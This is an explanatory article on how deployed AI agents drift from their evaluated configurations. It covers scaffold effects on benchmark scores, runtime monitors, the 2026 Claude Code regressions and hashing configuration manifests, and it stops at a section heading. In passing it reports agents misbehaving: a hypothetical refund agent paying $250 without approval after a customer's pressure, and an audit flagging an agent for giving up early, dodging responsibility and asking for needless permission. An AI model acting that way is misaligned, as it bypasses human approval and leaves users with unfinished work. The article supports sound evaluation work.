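# Measuring drift between an evaluated AI model and its deployed agentic configuration

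## What counts as a match between an evaluated and a deployed agent?

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The software gives the model instructions and a list of tools (functions such as "search the order database" or "issue a refund"), carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the model ends the task or a limit stops it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do research. Before release, a developer normally evaluates an agent by giving it tasks and grading what it does, and the results then support claims about the agent that users run. The results apply to the deployed agent only as far as it matches the evaluated one. The two seldom match exactly, and the deployed agent keeps changing after release.

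The software around the model is called a scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can change the score substantially. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games with the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. The same model scored 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for a later model, 62.7% against 98.6% at the same reasoning effort.

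Both numbers in such a pair depend on the scaffold as well as the model. *DCAS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, therefore treats a claim of the form "model X achieves Y%" as incomplete until it names the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that an evaluation meant to assess the deployed combination should treat the scaffold as part of what it measures.

Some mismatches are deliberate. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations of GPT-5.6 without the system-level safeguards used in its products, because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its safety standard. The deployed system is therefore presumably safer than the evaluated one.

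### Writing the agent down

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether agents have got worse, defines an agent as a tuple of four parts, A = (π, T, μ, ω). Here π is the prompt (instructions, persona, goals), T the set of tools, μ the model with its version and sampling settings, and ω the orchestration, meaning the control flow that governs tool use and multi-step execution. Two additions make the tuple fit for comparing a tested agent with a running one:

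C = (π, T, μ, ω, m, ρ)

The evaluated agent is the configuration that the developer tested, and the deployed agent is the configuration that users run. An agent's configuration, C, includes its memory m and its permissions ρ. The memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier sessions, and it can change every day without a new release. The permissions determine which actions take effect, so the same refund call may succeed under one account and fail under another.

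The example throughout is an online shop whose agent handles refund requests through five activities. Lookup (L) finds the order, Policy check (P) checks whether it qualifies, Approval (A) gets a human's consent, Refund (R) pays the money, and Notify (N) tells the customer. Refunds above $100 need approval. In the evaluation, 60% of the orders exceeded $100 and the agent handled every order correctly, so 60% of its runs went L-P-A-R-N and 40% went L-P-R-N.

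### Traces, logs and specifications

A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls, arguments and results in one run. Formal definitions differ in what they include. Bhardwaj's trace is a sequence of steps, each with its action, tool, output and cost. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which checks agents against procedural rules, records each tool call's name, arguments, result and position. The arguments matter a good deal for the refund agent, because nobody can tell from the letter R whether it paid out $40 or $400, and the approval rule can't be checked without the amount.

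A trace also differs from the outcome, which Anthropic defines as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its trace with a message that the flight is booked even though the airline's database contains no reservation.

An event log is a collection of traces in a form that software can analyse. Each trace is one case, and each event in it has an activity label and normally a time. Business software usually supplies these labels, but agents produce free text. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats each session as a case and uses a language model to read all the sessions, define a shared set of activities and label every turn, so that differently worded requests for confirmation count as the same activity. Comparing two logs labelled this way cannot reveal a change in anything the labels leave out.

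A specification is the standard for judging traces. It can be a reference process, which describes the expected sequences: L, then P, then A if the amount exceeds $100, then R, then N. It can also be a set of rules, such as "no refund above $100 without earlier approval". This rule is much looser than the process, since an agent that skips Lookup can still satisfy it.

Drift is a difference in behaviour between the evaluated agent and the deployed agent on comparable inputs. Agents are nondeterministic, so the same configuration and input can produce different traces. Bhardwaj writes this as τ ~ A(x), where τ is a trace drawn from the agent's distribution for input x. Drift is therefore a difference between the two agents' distributions, and a difference between two individual traces is not enough to establish it.

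A simpler statistic comes from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely. It takes the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

The function g maps a request to a type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorising an action. If a new version of the refund agent sends every request for approval, the outcome changes for the small orders and D is 0.4. *RADE* treats a nonzero D as a reason to inspect the affected requests rather than as a failure, since the new outcome may be better. D does not detect changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

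Another difficulty is that the formula gives each version one outcome per request, while a nondeterministic agent may have several. If an agent escalates a certain borderline request half the time, two runs will disagree on it with probability 0.5, even though the agent hasn't changed. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) ran one unchanged financial research agent seven times on 18 questions, and 15 to 28 grading criteria flipped between consecutive runs. To account for such variation, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, count a difference as drift only when it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of one configuration.

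### Three questions inside one

Asking whether the deployed agent is "the same" as the evaluated one combines three questions: are the components the same, does the behaviour resemble the evaluated behaviour, and does the behaviour obey the rules? Answering the first requires configuration records, the second requires two sets of traces, and the third requires traces and a specification. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as some versions of the refund agent show.

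| Deployed refund agent | Same components? | Behaves as evaluated? | Obeys the approval rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a new model and treats every order as before | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a new prompt and seeks approval for every refund | No | No | Yes |
| Has the old configuration, but pays $250 unapproved after a customer insists that a manager has already agreed | Yes | No | No |
| Is an exact copy of a weaker agent that skipped some approvals in its evaluation too | Yes | Yes | No |

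The agent that seeks approval for everything breaks no rule, but 40% of its traces have changed, and staff now handle 1,000 approvals per 1,000 orders instead of 600. The case of the insistent customer is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. If the evaluation included no such customer, the evaluated agent might have paid out too. If so, the agent has not drifted, and the problem is a gap in the evaluation's coverage.

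Kang and colleagues provide evidence that components and behaviour are separate matters. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, stored memories and prompts, then tested them on 96 multiple-choice compliance scenarios from 12 regulated domains, pushing back after the first decision. Swapping the model changed the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points for one pair and 2.5 for another. For the third pair, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the difference was 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +3.5. This does not show drift for the third pair, but it also does not rule out a gap as large as either of the other two. The 2.5-point result is also fragile, because its interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for testing several pairs.

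In the same experiment, every model stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking an agent whether it will comply could not have detected any of these differences. Matching the evaluated agent also does not guarantee compliance. GLM-5.3-Flash complied in 93.8% of its baseline runs, so a perfect copy of that agent would be expected to break policy in about 6% of such situations.

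How closely two agents match also depends on how detailed the comparison is. For example, if 600 of 1,000 orders are above $100, a deployed agent might seek approval for 550 of them and, needlessly, for 50 of the smaller orders. Its log would contain 60% L-P-A-R-N and 40% L-P-R-N, exactly the same proportions as in the evaluation, even though 50 large refunds went out without approval. Comparing only final answers can also hide differences. Elkoussy and Perez show two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about code. In one run it searched and read the files, but in the other it made no retrieval calls and so broke every rule in their procedure.

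### Where the differences come from

Model updates are the most obvious source of mismatch. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name (the name other programs use to call it), and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can assign an existing API name to an updated version, so μ may have changed even if its entry in a configuration file has not.

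The systems that serve a model can also change its behaviour. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bugs were in the infrastructure, routing logic and compilation pipelines.

Scaffold edits caused a separate episode in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and an instruction to write less. The API was unaffected. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff missed them in internal use partly because they were running different builds from the public.

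An agent's tools also change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) examined servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to outside tools. The same call to create a GitHub repository, with no privacy setting specified, produced a public repository under version 1.3.0 of GitHub's server and a private one under version 1.4.0. Some servers also change what a tool does without changing its published description, so comparing descriptions would not reveal the difference. Such revisions are common enough that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 123 tool servers, each in several versions.

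A match also depends on the inputs. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took conversations representative of its predecessor's recent traffic and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. OpenAI cautioned that traffic drifts and that the range of contexts in production is hard to reconstruct faithfully.

An agent's memory accumulates with use. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' memory, then set tasks to which those preferences did not apply. In all eight models, the agents chose worse tool-call parameters, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke the effect, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

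A careful list of releases would miss several of these changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent over time and found that its performance also changed when no production release was recorded.

### Conformance checking and runtime verification

Two older fields offer methods for judging traces. The first is process mining, the analysis of event data from business processes, which Wil van der Aalst and others developed at Eindhoven University from the late 1990s. One of its methods, conformance checking, compares an event log with a reference process and reports where they disagree, usually with scores between 0 and 1. An auditor might use it to find out whether every purchase order above a million euros received two checks. Behaviour in the log that the process forbids lowers a score called fitness, while behaviour that the process allows but that never occurs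 in the log lowers a score called precision. Modern methods find the deviations in a trace by computing an alignment, which is the step-by-step matching of the trace to an allowed sequence that has the smallest total penalty for mismatches.

Runtime verification comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that checks programs against mathematically exact rules. The rules are typically written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time that Amir Pnueli brought to the study of programs in 1977. The most ambitious formal methods examine every possible execution of a system. Bhardwaj considers that infeasible for agents, whose possible states are effectively unlimited because they include natural language. Runtime verification checks one execution at a time. A program called a monitor reads a formal rule and the events of a single run, and reports whether the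 rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. If the refund agent pays $250 without prior approval, the monitor can report a violation at that event, or block the payment if it receives the call before the tool runs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

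Both methods compare traces with a specification, so they can miss changes in how often the agent follows each permitted sequence. Suppose the deployed refund agent starts asking for approval on most small orders, and its log shifts to 90% L-P-A-R-N and 10% L-P-R-N. The reference process includes both sequences and both still occur, so fitness and precision don't change, and a monitor for the approval rule reports no violations. Detecting the shift requires statistically comparing the deployed traces with the evaluated ones.

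## How much can behaviour change while the model stays the same?

In 2026, several research groups kept an agent's model fixed and changed the scaffold around it. A single model's success rate changed by 0 to 28 percentage points, and the way the agent worked often changed more than its score did.

### Success rates in different scaffolds

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, which agents answer by searching the web, reading files and running code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easier Level 1 and 86 from Level 2. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. ReAct, a standard agent loop, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Planner-actor-rater gives the same model three roles: a planner, an actor, and a rater that reviews the work and can send it back.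 Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, which answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. A technical fault complicates this result. Anthropic's API sometimes returned an error code that the client software could not read, and this ended many of the Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. Starace calculated the gap between the best and worst scaffold with those runs counted as wrong answers, and again with them left out. At Level 2 the gaps, in percentage points, were:

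| Model | Faulty runs counted as wrong | Faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Leaving out the faulty runs may overstate how well the planning scaffolds performed. The fault arose when agents fetched web pages, so the remaining runs may include fewer of the hard questions. Opus did better with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct whether the faulty runs were left out or counted as wrong. When they were counted as wrong, the lead was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 22. Starace calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the questions with replacement and recalculating the difference each time. All attempts at a question were kept together because they are not independent.

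The evidence for GPT-5.5 is much weaker. The difference between the best and worst scores can't be negative, so chance alone will produce some gap among three scaffolds.

The ReAct agent also had different tools from the other two (a web browser instead of web search, and no text editor), so the 28 points measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

Starace expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this was true of the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap of all.

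Coding agents showed smaller gaps. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on the same 50 command-line tasks, for 300 trials in all. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. With only 50 tasks, these differences are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0 to 18 points for the 8-point gap and −8 to +12 points for the 2-point gap, so the experiment can't rule out a harness effect of 10 points for either model.

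Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built a minimal harness, an improved one and a full one with self-checks and recovery from errors. They ran three models twice in each harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Switching from the minimal harness to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the scores of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. They calculate that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

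Much of that ratio comes from the study's design, since the researchers chose models with similar scores and deliberately different harnesses. They also report six cases in which the ranking of two models reversed from one harness to another. Three of those involve a lead of half a point, or one solved attempt in 200.

The same paper cites a public example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL. The scores come from a leaderboard published by the software vendor Morph, not from a controlled experiment, so differences in budgets or settings may explain part of the gap.

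Leaderboard scores also vary when the scaffold and model are nominally the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates this variation on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Five combinations of scaffold and model appeared more than once, at different dates, and their scores had a median range of 5.4 points. Among models listed with at least two scaffolds, the median range between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. The scaffold effect is therefore probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it somewhat, because ranges tend to grow with the number of entries and one model appeared with nine scaffolds. One of the five repeated combinations varied by 116 problems out of 500, or 23 points, so the names of a scaffold and model can omit details that greatly affect the score.

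*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found differences of up to 27 points between scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The comparison used 15 tasks with one trial of each, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Different behaviour behind similar scores

Two scaffolds can reach similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. Vats and Golev found that with Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, or 41 times as many. With MiniMax, the ratio was 42. OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns, so most of the difference comes from how much text it sent per turn. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because the intervals for the two scaffolds are too far apart, but some of it may come from differences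 in how the scaffolds report their totals.

The harnesses also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 6 runs with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax, while Goose and OpenCode never did. This difference could matter more to a user than a few points of success rate, because somebody has to catch the wrong solutions. Vats and Golev describe a characteristic pattern of failures for each harness that recurs with both models, but the evidence is less clear for the patterns other than OpenHands-SDK's wrong solutions. For example, they associate reasoning failures with Goose, which had 35, but OpenCode had 31.

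*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code. The model scored 82.1% in both, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Since the scores were equal, the model must have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other. Some of these outcomes might also differ between two runs of the same agent, so the scaffold is not necessarily responsible for all 12.

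The agent's approach to the tasks changed more clearly. Opus 4.5 examined material as images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 1% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they diagnosed the cause of a problem and fixed it, compared with 67.8% when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it.

In the GAIA experiment, too, the scaffold changed how many tool calls the agents made. At Level 2, Starace counted an average of 22 per attempt with ReAct, 8.8 with planner-actor-rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. A monitor that flags unusually long runs would need a different threshold for each scaffold, even with the same model and the same questions.

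No single number describes how sensitive a model is to its scaffold. For Opus 4.5, the gap between two scaffolds was 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro and zero on CORE-Bench. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Vats and Golev cite scores for the same model of 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, with a 65-fold difference in input tokens.

### Do the same models come out ahead?

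A developer might accept that scores shift with the scaffold but hope that the better model stays better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures this with a statistic called inter-scaffold reliability. It estimates how far two scaffolds, picked at random and used on the same n tasks, would agree about the differences between models:

ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n)

Here σ²_M is the variance in models' general ability, which persists across tasks and scaffolds. σ²_IM is the variance from some models doing especially well on particular tasks, and σ²_MA is the variance from some doing especially well in particular scaffolds. σ²_e is the remaining variance, including chance. With many tasks, the terms divided by n become negligible, and the result depends on the size of σ²_M relative to σ²_MA.

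*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated ρ from 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks in the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The estimates ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. If the number of tasks is large, 0.151 means that σ²_MA is more than five times σ²_M, so a change of scaffold could easily change which model looks best. The 95% intervals for the two benchmarks, 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947 respectively, don't overlap, so the benchmarks probably differ. But the intervals are wide, each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and many combinations were missing, so the exact value of 0.151 deserves little weight.

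Rankings can stay stable across scaffolds even when behaviour changes. CORE-Bench Hard has the highest inter-scaffold reliability of the nine benchmarks, yet Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench differed between two scaffolds on almost a third of the tasks. The pooled analysis of all nine benchmarks also supports this, giving an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model.

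The same data are more encouraging for a developer who deploys exactly what was tested, because the reliability of the ranking was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold.

### Small effects on measured safety

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reached a more reassuring result about safety. The study tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each question went to the model in a plain API call and through three scaffolds: ReAct; a critic that reviews the first answer; and map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. The excluded responses included 2,000 that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini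 3 Pro.

ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and the critic also changed it by less than one point. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference within 2 points either way would be too small to matter, and used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a larger difference. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because it may find no effect only because there is too little data. For ReAct, the significance test found an effect and the equivalence test ruled out one larger than 2 points, so the effect is probably real but negligible by Gringras's standard.

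Map-reduce lowered safety by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the scaffold gave the model each part of the question without the answer options, so the model was answering open questions for much of the process. When Gringras added the options to every part, 40% to 89% of the loss disappeared. In a separate test without scaffolds, converting the same items from multiple-choice to open questions shifted safety scores by 5 to 20 points. With the format held constant, scaffolds typically differed by less than 2 points.

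The format effect alone is a problem for anyone relying on an earlier multiple-choice evaluation, since customers seldom attach answer options to their messages. The question format can also change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best on open ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The most important reason is probably that the scaffolds in the safety study did little. Its version of ReAct called the model again only after a tool call, and Gringras found a tool call in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct records with the relevant data. In the other three quarters, the model answered the first time it was called, much as it did without a scaffold. A GAIA question needs a long series of searches and file reads, and the scaffold affects the model's input at every step. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to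 long tasks of this kind.

The studies also measure different things. GAIA and the coding benchmarks score completed tasks, while the safety benchmarks score answers. None of the four studies shows what an agent does when it has a payment tool and is dealing with a persuasive customer, so the small effects in the safety study are weak evidence about the safety of an agent's actions.

Averages can also hide large effects. Map-reduce worsened Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score by 16.8 points and improved Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. These changes nearly cancel in an average, but a company deploying either model would see the full effect. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each model in each configuration, and the GAIA results suggest the same.

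Sample size explains some of the remaining difference. The safety study had roughly 2,000 to 2,600 responses for each model in each scaffold, enough to distinguish a negligible effect from an undetected one. The coding study had only 50 tasks, so its gaps of 0 to 8 points don't show that harnesses have little effect on success.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

These experiments compare scaffolds that differ in many ways at once. Updates to a deployed agent are usually smaller, but they can also change its behaviour. The three changes that Anthropic blamed for the complaints about Claude Code all left the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as they were:

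| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after a session had been idle | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on the length of messages added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

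Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it answers or acts. Claude Code sends it as a setting with each request, so it belongs to μ, the model and its settings, even though changing it doesn't change the weights. Anthropic lowered the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could raise it again, but most kept the default, and they complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.

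A programming error deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation history so that the reasons for each edit and tool call remain available. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper, but the software cleared it on every later turn. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost. The agent became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. A refund agent with this fault would still have its request for approval in the history, but not the concerns about the order that led to the request. Anthropic believes the fault probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because each request had to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached.

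In the new system prompt, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse.

### Why internal evaluations missed the problems

The reason differs for each change. Anthropic's testing did show the effect of lower effort, with medium effort giving slightly less intelligent results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but it misjudged what users wanted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, which is too sweeping for this change.

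The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an evaluation that runs each task in a new session without a long pause would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from the people looking for it. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

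Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks without measuring a loss, because its set of evaluations was too narrow. During the investigation, it used a broader set and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and running more evaluations raises the chance of a false alarm, but a drop of the same size in both models makes that less likely.

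The changes were harder to detect because their dates overlapped. Between March 26 and April 7, a user might have had lower effort, the reasoning bug, both or neither. The result looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic could not at first easily distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. These promises don't cover everything users noticed. According to InfoQ, some users complained that Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs show it. One commenter also objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one.

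### Stella Laurenzo's audit

Before Anthropic published its explanation, one customer had used her own records to measure a change. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies Stella Laurenzo as the person behind an anonymous-looking GitHub account. She used the account in early April to complain publicly that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Her analysis covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

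The clearest finding was that the agent read code less often before changing it. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, and that the agent began to rewrite whole files instead of making targeted edits. Laurenzo also had a script that ran when the agent tried to stop and flagged it for giving up early, avoiding responsibility for problems or asking for needless permission. The script recorded no violations before March 8 and an average of 10 a day from then to the end of the month.

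These figures describe behaviour directly, without a benchmark or a judgement of code quality. However, they come from one group's work, and the number of reads could have changed if the tasks did, although Laurenzo described the work as very consistent. A commenter on Hacker News' *Issue* also quotes a passage from the report stating that Claude Opus 4.6 produced it from the session logs, so an independent recount would be useful.

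Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the same discussion that one of the two main causes of what she saw was a February setting that hides the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting how much it reasons. If the hidden text was also missing from her session files, the setting could explain her finding that reasoning had become shallower, but not why the agent read fewer files before editing. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

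Anthropic's later explanation supports part of the audit. InfoQ notes that the explanation doesn't confirm every claim, but considers the symptoms a close match for the three causes. Anthropic added the length limits about two weeks after Laurenzo filed her complaint, so at most two of the three causes can be relevant. The rise in violations began four days after the reduction in effort and well before the reasoning bug, so of the known causes only the lower effort could have started it. The bug could have added to the problem from March 26. Forgetfulness and odd tool choices would be consistent with fewer reads before edits, but Anthropic gives no figures for reads.

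The explanation also does not account for a decline in February, when Laurenzo says the trouble started. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month. If her earlier sessions used a previous model, her comparison may reflect the change of model as well as the changes around it.

### When only the serving changes

Behaviour can also change when the prompt, the tools and the scaffold stay the same. A provider serves a model by running its weights on particular hardware, with software that routes requests and turns the model's calculations into text. Anthropic uses three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on all of them.

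InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes the three bugs of August and September 2025, each of which affected a different part of this process. A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour on August 31. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the hardware. It disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

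Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' reports did not point to one cause. An average over all requests would have hidden much of the damage. For instance, if a fault affects 16% of requests and lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points, the overall rate falls by only 3.2 points.

Agents may be affected more often than this suggests, because they make many requests in one task. If each of ten requests had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, 83% of tasks would include at least one misrouted request, compared with 16% if a single server handled all ten. In either case, the model's name and version in the agent's configuration file would have been the same before, during and after the fault.

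## How can one verify which model and configuration are running?

A company that runs an agent controls most of its parts and can compare them directly with the parts it evaluated. The usual exception is the model, which often runs on a provider's servers, so the company sees only the model's name, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its responses.

### The configuration manifest

A manifest lists an agent's components, with a version or a cryptographic hash for each. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice any edit, even one extra space, gives a different one. An operator can therefore check whether two long prompts are identical by comparing their hashes.

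Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on agents built from small open-weight models in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. The declared manifest describes the agent in the evaluation report, and the observed manifest describes the running agent. The check passes only if every pair of hashes matches. In one example, the system prompt's hash begins with c23ca1 in the declared manifest and f957c9 in the observed one, while the hashes for the model, tools, document retrieval, runtime software and output processing all match. The comparison identifies the prompt as the component that changed, which a drop in the success rate could not do.

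A manifest for the refund agent could cover the parts of its configuration as follows:

| Component | What the manifest records | What can change while the record stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version name, or a hash of the weights if the company hosts them | Weights and serving software behind a provider's version name |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the choice of each token is), reasoning effort, output limit | Provider defaults that the company can't see |
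| Prompt | Hash of the full text that the scaffold sends | Text that the provider adds |
| Tools | Hash of the names, descriptions and parameters | The code that runs when the agent calls a tool |
| Scaffold | Hash of the installed build and its dependencies | Prompts and settings that the scaffold downloads |
| Memory | Hash of a snapshot | Everything the agent stores afterwards |
| Permissions | Accounts, roles and spending limits | Rules inside the payment system |

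An operator can easily hash the wrong thing. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex downloads its prompts from a server and keeps an installed copy only as a fallback, so a hash of the installed program would not reflect a change to the downloaded prompt. Another agent, Pi, writes the date and the working directory into its prompt, so a hash of the final text changes every day even if nobody has edited anything. An operator can avoid both problems by capturing the prompt as the scaffold sends it and replacing fields such as the date with placeholders before hashing.

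*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends keeping the tool descriptions in the exact form that the model receives, because their wording and order both influence which tool it picks.

Some settings cannot be recorded. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, lists the sampling settings of the systems it tested. For Qwen3.6-27B, it gives a temperature of 1.0 and several other values. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, it gives the reasoning effort but lists the temperature as "default". Two manifests that both list "default" will match even if the provider changed the default between them.

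Su and colleagues measured how much outputs can change when a manifest omits some settings. On 120 tasks, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33% of the outputs. Adding an instruction through the chat template, the formatting that wraps each message before it reaches the model, changed 78%. Every hash still matched because the manifest covered neither the temperature nor the template. At least 90% of the outputs also passed the ordinary scoring, so the changes would have been hard to detect from the success rate too.

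### Changes behind a fixed name

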